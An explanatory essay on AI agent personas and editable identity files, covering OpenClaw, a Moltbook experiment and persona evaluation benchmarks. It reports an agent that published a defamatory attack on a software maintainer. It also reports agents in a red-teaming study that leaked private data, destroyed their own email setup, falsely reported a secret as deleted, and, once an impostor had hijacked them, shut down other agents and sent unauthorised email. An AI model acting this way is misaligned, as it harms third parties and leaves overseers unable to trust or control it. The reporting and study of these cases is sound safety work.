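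It is unknown whether matched personalities lead people to rely too much on an agent. Ju and Aral acknowledge that a single 40-minute session cannot show this. After a few weeks, people might stop checking an agent they like working with, or they might learn its weaknesses and check it more.

Matching an assistant to each user's personality also requires finding out what that personality is. A short survey is fairly harmless if people know what it is for. A system that infers personality from months of messages would hold a psychological profile that its owner could use for other purposes, such as tailoring ads to each user. For example, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3 to write iPhone ads aimed at people with high or low levels of each Big Five trait in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*.

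Developers could avoid personality tests by matching agents to people by group, such as country of birth. In the first version of their paper, Ju and Aral reported that extraverted agents improved ad text for people born in Latin America and lowered image quality for people born in East Asia. They now describe such differences as exploratory. Even if the differences are real, they are averages, so a developer who assigned agents by country of birth would give many people the wrong one because of a stereotype.

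A simpler option is to let users choose the agent's personality, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, which offered personalities such as Cynic, Listener and Nerd. The company then needs no hidden profile, and a user who finds the Listener too soft can switch to the Cynic. Users know which personality they have picked, though they may still pick the one they enjoy over the one that improves their work.

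## What happens when deployed agents carry their identity in editable files?

When users choose from a menu of personalities, the company still writes the profiles. By 2026, companies such as Perplexity and CollectivIQ were also offering workplace agents with names and job roles. Users of the personal assistant OpenClaw write the profiles themselves. OpenClaw stores an agent's identity in text files on the user's machine, and by default both the user and the agent can edit them.

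OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, a page of its documentation, lists the purpose of each file:

- SOUL.md holds the persona, tone and boundaries.
- IDENTITY.md holds the agent's name, general manner and emoji.
- AGENTS.md holds its operating rules, including how to use its memory.
- USER.md describes the person it works for.
- MEMORY.md holds facts and decisions that the agent should keep for the long term.

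According to OpenClaw's *Agent runtime*, the harness copies these files into the system prompt on the first turn of a new session. MEMORY.md is meant only for private sessions with the user, so the agent starts a group chat with different text about itself and its past. Its behaviour in a private test may therefore not predict its behaviour in a group. The harness also shortens files longer than 20,000 characters unless the user raises the limit, so part of a very long profile may never reach the model.

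OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* reproduces the default persona, which begins by telling the agent that it is "becoming someone". It ends with an invitation to update the file as the agent learns who it is, and a request to tell the user about any change. Unlike drift during a long conversation, an edit to the file changes the starting point of every later session.

### Thirteen agents on Moltbook

Moltbook is a Reddit-like forum for AI agents, with more than 200,000 verified agents and 2 million posts by spring 2026. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues at Columbia University (2026) ran 13 OpenClaw agents there for a week to compare the influence of the persona, the model and the operating rules on the agents' behaviour. A scheduled task woke each agent about every 20 minutes, for roughly 400 sessions per agent. In each session,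 the agent had to answer replies, read the newest posts, comment on some and write its own post if it had something to say.

The control agent had OpenClaw's default files and ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. Four agents had a different SOUL.md, four ran on a different model and four had extra rules in AGENTS.md. In the table, "questions" means question marks per 100 sentences, and "objections" means phrases such as "I disagree", "however" or "but" per 100 sentences.

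| Agent | Difference from the control | Words per message | Questions | Objections | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 91.93 | 7.8 | 10.8 | 8 |
| Oracle | SOUL.md | 9.30 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 5 |
| Mirror | SOUL.md | 84.25 | 4.8 | 7.7 | 4 |
| Contrarian | SOUL.md | 122.10 | 23.4 | 32.7 | 7 |
| Explainer | SOUL.md | 261.47 | 6.2 | 10.6 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | Model | 95.60 | 0.0 | 15.4 | 1 |
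| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Model | 144.48 | 2.6 | 13.6 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Model | 190.85 | 1.6 | 20.2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Model | 215.87 | 2.1 | 16.3 | 5 |
| Drifter | Free to act, no memory | 66.24 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 5 |
| Sentinel | Cautious, with memory | 84.50 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Maverick | Free to act, with memory | 88.99 | 18.6 | 6.3 | 8 |
| Ghost | Cautious, no memory | 93.15 | 5.3 | 7.0 | 11 |

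Average length varied 28-fold between agents with different personas, but only from 91.93 to 215.87 words between models, including the control's. Wilson and colleagues conclude in their abstract that personality is the dominant influence on behaviour, but write later in the paper that no layer dominates universally.

The wide range comes from two agents whose files addressed length almost directly. Oracle's SOUL.md included the line "One precise sentence beats a paragraph", and Explainer's had instructions to unpack every idea fully and give long responses headers or numbered steps. The other two personas, Mirror and Contrarian, averaged 84 and 122 words. That difference of 38 words is smaller than the 124 between the longest and shortest averages across the five models, so without Oracle and Explainer, the model affected length more than the persona did.

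Much of the rest also tests whether agents follow instructions. Oracle never asked a question because its file had a rule against it, and Contrarian objected most because its file included an instruction to challenge popular opinions. The scheduled prompt for these agents also included an instruction to engage "per your SOUL.md personality". GPT-5.4 also asked no questions, though its files had no such rule, so changing the model can have the same effect as an explicit instruction.

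Oracle could have provided a more interesting test, because its file told it to post or comment only once per long session, while the instructions shared by all 13 agents told it to comment in every session. The number of messages would show which instruction Oracle followed, but Wilson and colleagues report only how long the messages were. Without the number of messages, their count of communities is also hard to interpret, since an agent that writes more has more chances to visit a new community.

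The scheduled prompts also differed. The control had to follow its SOUL.md personality, while the agents on other models only had to "engage with the platform", so differences from the control could come from either the model or the prompt. There was also only one agent per condition, and its 400 sessions were not independent trials, because OpenClaw kept one continuous session per agent and earlier messages could influence later ones. An agent that happened to start with long posts could then imitate them. Some of the agents also talked to each other.

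The continuous session also complicates the results for memory. Ghost had instructions to be cautious and to treat every session as a fresh start, yet it visited the most communities. Wilson and colleagues suggest this was because it had no memory and so formed no habits. But Drifter had no memory either and visited only five communities. Both agents may also still have had earlier conversations in their context.

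The study shows that a persona file can strongly affect how an agent writes among strangers on a live platform, not only in a laboratory. It did not measure judgement or safety. Nobody scored whether Oracle's nine words were wise or wrong, or whether any of the agents gave bad advice, revealed private information or followed a stranger's harmful request.

### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

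A case from February 2026 bears more directly on safety. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he recounts that an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to the code and he closed the request. The project required each contribution to have a human who understood it, and he had reserved this small task for beginners.

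The agent responded with a public blog post of about 1,100 words that named him in the title. It had searched his past contributions and looked for personal information about him. In the post, it accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact. In a second post, the agent listed the lessons it had learned, including that a contributor's history can be used to expose hypocrisy. It later apologised but kept submitting code to other projects.

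The agent's operator came forward anonymously some days later and described the project as a social experiment. According to the statement that Shambaugh published, the operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, schedule its own reminders and blog frequently about its work. Most of the operator's later messages were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me".

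The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before the agent published it. In the statement, the operator wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably leaving out a "not". After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator replied only that it should act more professionally.

### What the identity file contained

The operator also released the agent's SOUL.md. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, push back when it was right and support free speech. Shambaugh stresses how ordinary the file is. It is a plain description of a character, with no jailbreak and no order to harm anyone.

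The omissions from Rathbun's file may matter as much as its contents. The default SOUL.md that Wilson and colleagues reprinted a few months later contains instructions to be careful with anything public, ask before acting externally when in doubt, and behave like a guest in someone's life. Rathbun's file has none of these instructions. It bans leaking private information and being an "asshole", and describes everything else as "fair game".

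A reader who knows the outcome can easily pick out lines in the file that fit the post, such as "Don't stand down", but other lines conflict with it. The ban on being an asshole should have discouraged a personal attack. The file also required brevity and limited the agent to one sentence wherever that was enough, though this rule may have applied only to direct answers.

It is unclear whether the agent wrote any of these lines. The operator did not know when "Don't stand down" and the line about free speech were added to the file. Spelling mistakes suggest that a person wrote some of the text. Shambaugh sees the lines that resemble AI writing as evidence that the agent edited its own file, perhaps after spending time on Moltbook.

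Many of those lines may instead come from a ready-made prompt in OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide*, which users can paste into their agent to make it rewrite its persona. The prompt's wording on hedging, brevity, swearing and calling out mistakes is nearly the same as in Rathbun's file. It also includes an instruction to delete every rule that could appear in an employee handbook, which might well include a rule about checking before acting in public. It is unknown whether the operator used this prompt. If so, the AI-sounding lines came from one rewrite that a person requested, rather than a gradual change of character. The two lines that the operator could not date do not come from this prompt or from the default file.

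### What the case cannot establish

Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a person wrote the post while posing as an AI. He thinks the operator most likely wrote part of the file and the agent changed or added some of it.

Shambaugh's main evidence that the agent acted autonomously is its activity record, which he reconstructed with data from GitHub, where the project keeps its code. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the post eight hours in. This makes it unlikely that a human was posing as the agent. It is weaker evidence that the operator didn't order the post, because the operator could have sent a single message at any time without interrupting the pattern.

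No outsider has the agent's full logs or a dated history of its SOUL.md, and the operator's identity and statement remain unverified. The operator switched between models from several companies, so it is unclear which one wrote the post. Even if the file is genuine and the operator did not order the attack, the file would be only one of several possible causes. The agent had standing instructions to blog about its work and had learned that the operator wanted it to respond without asking. Blogging about a rejected contribution was close to its normal duties, though making a personal attack was not.

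To find out how much the file contributed, researchers would have to replay the rejection many times on the same model, with and without the suspect lines. The incident alone does show that an agent with a public blog and little supervision can harm a person's reputation with a post that nobody reviewed first.

*Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) describes Tom, an agent that, like Rathbun, published a grievance. Wikipedia had blocked Tom from editing. Tom conceded that it was a bot, but wrote on its blog that the site's policies assume a person with standing who persists from one session to the next. In the passages Lewis quotes, the agent criticises the policy and the questions about Tom's identity but does not attack a named editor. The case suggests that an agent can publicly object to a refusal without attacking anyone personally, but it does not explain why the two agents behaved differently.

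### Agents that serve several people

OpenClaw's files are written for an agent with one owner. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when other people can also talk to the agent. They gave six OpenClaw agents email accounts, access to a chat server and broad control over their own machines. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could change every file in their workspace, including their own operating rules. For two weeks, twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

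The agents obeyed most requests from people who did not own them, as long as the requests didn't look harmful. One gave a researcher the details of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. Another refused a direct request for a social security number but later disclosed it, along with a bank account number. In a third case, an agent named Ash wiped its own email setup to protect a secret it had promised to keep for someone other than its owner. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the message containing it was still in the mailbox on the provider's server.

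None of these failures required a change to an identity file. The agents had tools and private information and were poor at judging whose interests came first. A better persona might have helped, but the study did not compare personas.

In two other cases, outsiders changed Ash's later behaviour. One researcher posed as Ash's owner and got it to delete the files that stored its memory, tool settings and character. He also changed its name and gave someone else administrative access. Another researcher gained lasting influence over the rules Ash followed. Ash then tried to shut down other agents, removed people from the chat server and sent emails without permission. It also shared the altered rules with another agent without being asked.

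Shapira and colleagues looked for single examples of each failure, so they report no failure rates. Many attempts to cause failures did not work. Agents refused to spread malicious messages or help forge an email, and several researchers failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. The study also had no comparison group of agents with read-only files. It therefore shows that outsiders can alter the text that governs such an agent, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use.

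These agents were also much less independent than MJ Rathbun appeared to be. They rarely used their scheduling tools to pursue a goal over time, and tended to ask for detailed instructions even when told to act on their own. Faulty scheduling software may explain part of this. The contrast is some reason to suspect that Rathbun's operator was more involved than the statement suggests. But Rathbun also had explicit orders to set reminders for almost everything, and it may have run on a different model.

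### Locking the files

A false claim in an agent's identity file can affect every later session, not just one chat. If the agent can edit the file, anyone who can influence the agent may be able to get it to change the file. The agent can also make a bad edit without outside influence, for instance by recording a misunderstanding as a permanent rule.

The simplest protection is to make SOUL.md read-only for the agent, as Wilson and colleagues did in their experiment. This keeps the persona text constant, but the agent's behaviour can still change through its other files. When Alisch and colleagues swapped memories between agents, memory affected personality test results about as much as the persona did. Locking SOUL.md would not have protected Ash either, because the altered rules reached Ash by another route.

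Locking every file would stop the agent from learning. OpenClaw's default AGENTS.md includes instructions for the agent to write down what it needs to remember and to update its rules after learning a lesson. A reasonable compromise is to lock the persona and the rules, let the agent propose changes to them, and have a person approve each one. The memory has to stay writable, so someone should read it regularly.

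Software can also check a file before loading it. Hermes, an agent framework from Nous Research, scans SOUL.md for security problems and uses a built-in identity if it cannot load the file. Such a scan may catch hidden commands, but it would probably have accepted Rathbun's file, which contained only plain advice about attitude.

A limit on the agent's actions would have been more dependable than a rule in SOUL.md. If the software had required a person's approval before the agent could post to the blog, the operator would have had to read the post first, whatever SOUL.md contained. Moving the rule to AGENTS.md would not add this safeguard, since both files are only text in the model's context.

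### Keeping a history

After the attack, Shambaugh asked to see the history of the agent's SOUL.md. A version history would have shown when "Don't stand down" appeared and perhaps who had added it. OpenClaw recommends keeping the files in Git, a program that records successive versions, and sets this up automatically in new workspaces if Git is installed. But Git records a version only when a person or the agent tells it to. An agent with full control of the machine might also be able to alter the record, so users should keep a copy somewhere the agent cannot write.

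The history should also include the model, because in the Moltbook experiment the same default persona produced messages more than twice as long on Opus 4.7 as on Gemini 2.5 Flash. It should also show which version of each file the agent had loaded, because an edit may not take effect at once. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* explains that a memory a Hermes agent saves during a session does not enter its system prompt until a new session starts. Investigators who looked only at the time of the edit could blame a sentence that was not yet in the agent's prompt.

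### Who answers for the text?

An identity file can have several authors. OpenClaw's developers write the default, the user changes it, the agent may add to it, and an outsider may influence what the agent adds. The company that made the model also affects how the agent interprets the file. Shapira and colleagues leave open how responsibility should be divided among these parties.

The person who runs the agent bears the most responsibility, because they can read the file, lock it and switch the agent off. If they left the file open to changes and never checked it, not having written a particular line is a weak excuse. Rathbun's operator let the agent keep running for six days after the attack. OpenClaw's developers also bear some responsibility, because by default they invite the agent to rewrite its own persona, even though they ask it to tell the user when it does.

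The agent wrote in a GitHub comment that its operator's guidance to stop arguing with maintainers came only after the incident, and that an operator can do little to an agent beyond adding a note to its prompt. The second point is wrong, since an operator can also take away the agent's accounts or shut it down. Shambaugh did not put much weight on the comment, which also contained the confused claim that the agent had deployed itself.

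Operators are hard to hold responsible if nobody can find them. Moltbook required only an unverified X account, and anyone could run OpenClaw on a home computer without registering. Shambaugh has called for rules that identify AI agents, make their owners traceable and hold operators liable, and that platforms would have to enforce.

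## How should an assistant with an assigned persona be evaluated?

The people who answer for a profile need to know what it does before users meet the agent. An overall score for the persona cannot tell them, because the same profile can make an agent more convincing, less accurate and more influential with its teammates. A developer should therefore test five things separately:

- Adherence: does the agent speak and act as its profile describes?
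- Task quality: does it do its job better or worse than it would without the profile?
- Safety and honesty: does the profile make it more likely to cause harm or to tell users something false?
- Stability: do these results still hold after hours of work?
- Effect on teammates: do the people and agents around it check less, defer more or do worse work?

Suppose an agent answers questions on a hospital's website as Dr Ana Ruiz, the invented immunologist. A patient asks if she is a real doctor, and the agent replies that it has a doctorate and sixty published papers. It has followed its profile, but it has led the patient to believe that a qualified person is advising them. If it had said it was an AI system with no degree, it would have passed the honesty test but might have failed the adherence test.

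The same claim would be harmless in a museum exhibit where visitors know that Ruiz is a character. Before testing, a developer has to decide which facts in the profile the agent may present as fiction and which ones a user might rely on. The tests should then include a playful question about her career and a sincere one about her qualifications.

### What PersonaGym measures

This conflict affects the scores in *PersonaGym* (Samuel, Zou and colleagues, 2024), a test of persona adherence that later studies have reused. GPT-4o generated 200 personas, chose suitable settings for each and wrote 10,000 questions. The models being tested had to describe what they would do in a situation, justify an action, speak in the persona's style, answer questions about themselves and respond to provocation without becoming toxic. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B scored each answer from 1 to 5, using a rubric with an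 example for every score.

Claude 3 Haiku came last of the ten models, with an average of 3.64. It refused to play its role 8.5 times as often as the model with the next most refusals, and often explained that it was an AI assistant without personal experience. Many of these refusals were probably unhelpful, since a model can say how a cowboy likes to travel without deceiving anyone. But the adherence score does not distinguish them from answers that correct a real misunderstanding.

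Eight of the ten models scored between 4.36 and 4.51, and the small Llama 3 8B tied with GPT-4.1 at 4.49. Samuel and colleagues conclude that a larger model is not necessarily better at playing a persona. The scores may also be close because good models can easily score high on this scale.

Even the "expected action" part of PersonaGym measures only what an agent says. For example, the agent describes what it would do if it ran out of water in the desert, but never has to do it. *Beyond Recall* (2026) points out that a model can keep a persona's voice without anticipating that person's decisions. PersonaGym also doesn't measure how a persona affects ordinary work, long sessions or teammates.

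### Stated traits and actions

An easier way to test adherence is to give an agent a questionnaire, asking whether it is cautious, for example, and compare its answers with its profile. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested whether such answers predict behaviour. They gave 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, questionnaires on the Big Five traits and self-control. The models then did tasks adapted from psychology, such as a card game that measures risk-taking. About 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52% were in the direction psychologists expect in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

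The researchers also assigned the models an agreeable persona and tested how well different measurements detected it. The persona had a clear effect on self-reported agreeableness, with a regression coefficient of 3.95. It had no significant effect on sycophancy (coefficient 0.03), measured by whether the model gave in to a user who disagreed with it about a moral dilemma. At least one other way of writing the persona did significantly affect sycophancy, but much less than it affected self-reported agreeableness. An agreeable person can still be firm about a moral question, so part of the gap may come from a poor match between the trait and the task.

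The same group therefore tried more specific questions in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). They asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions towards a particular behaviour, such as turning over cards carefully in a card game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers correlated with behaviour at 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.67 for honesty about the model's own confidence. In separate conversations, the correlations were −0.07 and 0.53. Personas made the answers more stable, but the correlations in separate conversations were still only 0.09 and 0.38.

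For sycophancy, answering the questionnaire probably changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict. A developer who uses a questionnaire should therefore run it in a separate session from the task. Specific questions may help the developer choose what to test, but they cannot replace the test.

Newer models also describe their own habits poorly. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) watched agents do 86 everyday tasks and classified their behaviour in 23 respects, such as when they asked the user a question. The researchers also had 14 models choose the option that best described their typical behaviour. These choices matched the models' most common behaviour 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% expected from random choices. GPT-5.6 Terra was right most often, at 69.6%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was close to chance, at 34.8%. These models had no assigned persona, so they were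 describing their default behaviour.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports that models' self-reports predicted their behaviour poorly, even when the test scenarios were built from the same statements as the questionnaire. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (2025) found that models with assigned personas were more consistent in more structured tasks, so a questionnaire may also make a persona look steadier than it is.

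An agent may follow some lines of its profile and ignore others. Song and colleagues told Gemma 4 31B to adopt its rarest behaviour in each of the 23 respects. On average, that behaviour rose from 3.6% to 23.0% of cases. Heavy use of decorative symbols rose from 16.5% to 98.4%, but citing sources throughout an answer rose only from 4.1% to 6.6%. A developer who sees the right tone and formatting could easily assume that the agent is following the rest of its profile too. The developer should test each line that matters separately, and repeat the test in each kind of work the agent will do. Wang and colleagues' consistency index is one way to compare the results.

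### Checking the judge

Most tests of open-ended behaviour depend on a judge model, and an expert profile can mislead the judge as easily as it misleads a person. If a judge gives an extra half-point to any answer in confident professional prose, a profile that makes the agent write that way will appear to improve its work by half a point, even if the advice is the same.

Samuel and colleagues compared the judges' scores with those of five human annotators for 100 personas on three older models. The average correlation for the overall score was about 0.75, but for single tasks it ranged from 0.40 to 0.85. In one case, three models answered as a 22-year-old London writer describing a work of art. The judges gave them 4.5, 4.5 and 4.0, while the annotators gave them 2.0, 2.0 and 3.0 because the answers lacked the language expected of a writer. Samuel and colleagues also replaced the judges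 and the model that wrote the questions, and found no significant differences. This shows that the judges agreed with each other, but they could all overrate superficial signs of a persona.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) found a sign that judge models share a bias with the models they assess. A group of judge models and 151 people rated 2,500 samples of behaviour, and the judges' ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.51. The models' self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09. For responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with the human ratings. Users may therefore find an agent unresponsive even when the agent and a judge model both rate it as responsive.

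Several checks can reduce these errors, though none removes them:

- *PsyAgent* (2026) used one fixed judge for every model and repeated the scoring with the rubric in reverse order.
- *PersonaArena* (2026) used three judges and a fourth model to settle large disagreements.
- *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (2025) scored each sentence separately, which can expose a lapse that an overall score would hide. Six people compared 250 pairs of sentences as a check on the judge.
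- Song and colleagues hid the model's name from the judge and had three people label 17 sessions. They then chose the judge that agreed best with the human majority, at 83.5%. Because they picked the winner on those same sessions, its accuracy elsewhere may be a little lower.

The judge's scores should be compared with human ratings on answers from every condition in the experiment. A judge that is wrong equally often with and without the profile mostly adds noise, but one that favours the profile's style creates a false effect. A program should replace the judge wherever it can check the result. Software can record whether the agent asked for approval before publishing, stayed under a word limit or used a tool without permission. Claims about credentials can be checked against a list of true facts about the agent, so that any sincere claim to a degree counts as a failure, however convincing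 it sounds.

### Saying what the test is for

A carefully scored test can still use unrealistic tasks or unrepresentative personas. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, in *Whose Personae?* (2025), reviewed 63 peer-reviewed studies that used personas with language models. They found that 43% aimed to represent an undifferentiated "general population", and only 35% discussed whether their personas were representative. In 60%, the interaction was one that real users would be unlikely to have. Only 16% focused on a specific domain, such as healthcare, while 44% aimed broadly at personalization.

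Batzner and colleagues searched for the word "persona" in papers from leading conferences, so their figures may not hold for research published elsewhere. Many of the studies used personas to stand for users, but Ruiz does not have to represent the average immunologist, so some of the criticism does not apply to her. Her developer still has to say what work she will do and who will rely on it. A good result with trial statisticians, who can recognise a bad answer, is weak evidence of how well she would serve patients.

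The review ends with a checklist that covers the application, the population, the source of the personas, how closely the experiment resembles real use, whether others can reproduce it and how far its results generalise. For an assistant, the most useful additions would be the exact text of the profile, the model version and the tools.

### Tests with teammates and colleagues

*CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, June 2026) measures how agents work together. In its four tasks, agents trade shapes to fill orders, choose between private and group investments, share clues about job candidates, or guide a partner along a route on a map. The researchers recorded the agents' results and messages, and asked the agents after every action how they understood the situation.

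One study compared two agent designs on four models. One design gave agents a paragraph describing their age, education, occupation and Big Five traits, and the other gave them instructions drawn from theories of collaboration, such as to keep track of what their teammates knew. The table shows the percentage of investments that went to the group.

| Model | Persona, three agents | Theory, three agents | Theory, nine agents |
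|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61.2 | 82.9 | 13.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.0 | 56.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 83.1 | 64.3 |

The theory helped three of the models cooperate in small groups, but much less in large ones. As the groups grew from three agents to nine, cooperation fell in all four models, but the agents' reported confidence in their shared understanding stayed level or rose slightly. The agents' statements, like the questionnaires, were a poor guide to their actions.

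The instructions also made some results worse. When agents could send only very short messages about the job candidates, GPT-5.5 and Qwen chose the right one in 100% of votes with personas and 0% with the theory. These percentages probably come from a single group of three agents, since every accuracy figure for this task is consistent with three votes.

CollabSim does not measure the effect of a persona, because it has no agent without persona-based or theory-informed text for comparison. Some of its numbers also need checking. In the trading task, the persona-based versions of Llama and Qwen have identical average wealth in each of the five conditions, which looks like a copying error. Chen and colleagues also give two figures, 5,260 and 3,672, for the wealth of Llama's theory-informed agents in groups of six.

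*PersonaScienceBench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tests how an agent works with different people. In each of its 200 scientific tasks, the agent has to consult a simulated researcher who has some of the information it needs. The researcher has either one of four detailed profiles or no profile. The agent never sees the profile and can learn about the researcher only from what the researcher writes.

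The profiles had no consistent effect on performance across 23 model configurations. When the researcher had a profile, the average score out of 100 rose from 26.4 to 31.6 for GPT-5 mini, fell from 43.5 to 37.6 for GPT-5.5 and stayed at 48.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The same model played both the agent and the researcher, so a change in either one's behaviour could have affected the score. For most models, each task ran only once with each profile.

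A colleague's profile affected how the agent communicated. GPT-6 Astra wrote about 1,120 more tokens per task for an agronomist who wanted detailed guidance than for a researcher with no profile. Part of this difference may be because the agronomist's main language was Mandarin, since token counts differ between languages. The number of tool calls hardly changed.

Measuring the process separately also showed progress that the final score did not capture. Among failed tasks that required the agent to ask for missing facts, it obtained all of them in 20% to 42% when the researcher had a profile and in none when the researcher did not.

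This benchmark would help a developer test whether an assistant copes with both terse and talkative colleagues. To test the assistant's own persona, the developer would have to keep the simulated researcher the same and change the assistant's profile. Wu and colleagues warn that a simulated researcher may not behave like a real one, so the developer would still need a final check with real people.

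### A worked test

To test how a persona's effect changes over time, a developer needs at least four measurements: early and late in a session, each with and without the profile. Suppose the developer plants errors in plans for vaccine trials and has the agent, Ruiz, review them. Every version of the agent gets the same model, tools, task instructions and plans. As in ContextEcho, the developer runs each test on a temporary copy of the session, so the agent can review the same plans again later.

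The scores below are invented. They give the percentage of planted errors that each version found.

| Version | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| No profile | 80 | 74 |
| Ruiz's profile | 82 | 70 |
| Same profile, paraphrased | 78 | 71 |
| Ruiz's profile with irrelevant CV details | 79 | 64 |

The effect of the original profile is the difference between the second row and the first:

Early effect = 82 − 80 = +2

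Late effect = 70 − 74 = −4

Change = −4 − (+2) = −6

The agent with a profile lost 12 points and the agent without one lost 6, so only 6 of the 12 points are associated with the profile. A developer who tested only the version with the profile might blame the persona for the whole fall, and one who tested only at the start would think that the profile helped.

The paraphrase has an early effect of −2 and a late effect of −3. It has the same meaning as the original, so the original's early gain of 2 points depends on the wording and is weak evidence of the effect of being an immunologist. Adding irrelevant details to the original profile lowers its score by 3 points early and 6 points late. This version is worth including because models are sensitive to such details in single answers.

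Some of these differences could still be due to chance. If each score is based on 400 planted errors and the agent finds each one independently, the standard error of the 6-point change is

√[(0.80 × 0.20 + 0.74 × 0.26 + 0.82 × 0.18 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 400] ≈ 4.2 points

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −14 to +2, so this test could not show that the profile's effect had changed. With 1,600 errors, the interval would run from about −10 to −2. Using the same plans for every version can make the comparison more precise, but putting several errors in one plan makes it less precise because those errors are not fully independent. Repeating whole sessions is also necessary, because one unusual early conversation can influence everything that follows.

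By the late test, each version has also written its own history, so the results reflect the effects of both the profile and the history. Because users experience both together, testing each version with its own history is right for a decision about deployment. To find out whether the profile itself causes a difference, the developer can also test every profile with the same history.

The same design works for the other targets. For honesty, the score could be the percentage of sincere questions that Ruiz answers by claiming a false credential. Rare failures need many trials, because even if none occurs in 100 independent attempts, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. For teammates, the score could be the percentage of planted mistakes that reviewers catch in her work with and without her title.

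### Published safety tests and customers' personas

Companies that build on a commercial model often rely on the safety tests in its system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model. Those results apply to the prompts the developer used, and a customer's profile changes the prompt. Lu and colleagues found that jailbreak personas made harmful answers far more common. Most commercial personas are nothing like these, but the finding shows that a model's safety score does not apply to every character it plays.

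Some published tests come closer to this situation. In system cards from 2025, Anthropic described audits in which another model wrote both system prompts and user messages to look for misbehaviour. Such an audit can cover many invented settings, and good results are a reason to choose one model over another. But an average across settings does not give the rate of misbehaviour for a particular profile, which may be higher.

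Developers also publish rules for the personas that operators (businesses that build on their models) assign. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lets an operator give Claude another name and personality, but not use the persona to remove Claude's core principles. Claude also must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec was more permissive about disclosure and let a developer assign a persona that was not forthright about being an AI. The same profile may therefore lead to different answers on different models, so a customer should check the current rules as well as the agent's behaviour.

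Only a test can show how often the model follows these rules. The rules also leave a gap that matters for Ruiz, because an agent could admit to being an AI and still claim that its advice comes from years of clinical experience. A hospital should test for that claim separately.

### When to test again

Running every test after each edit would be expensive, so the amount of testing should depend on what changed. The scheme below is a proposal, and a hospital would need stricter rules than a museum.

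| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Wording, layout, name or other small details | A short set of fixed tasks and honesty questions |
| Job title, credentials, goals or values | All five targets |
| Underlying model | All five targets |
| Tools, permissions or type of user | All five targets, with new tasks for the new situation |
| Memory or compaction method | Stability, and safety late in a session |

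Developers should run the short set of tests even after a change of layout, because Ye and colleagues found that turning a paragraph into a list could greatly reduce cooperation. If the result is unexpected, they should run the remaining tests.

The software can enforce this by comparing the profile it is about to load with the last version that passed, and starting only if they match. This would also detect an edit by the agent itself, but not a change in the agent's memory or a model that a supplier has updated under the same name. The developer should therefore also run the short set on a schedule and have people review a sample of real sessions.
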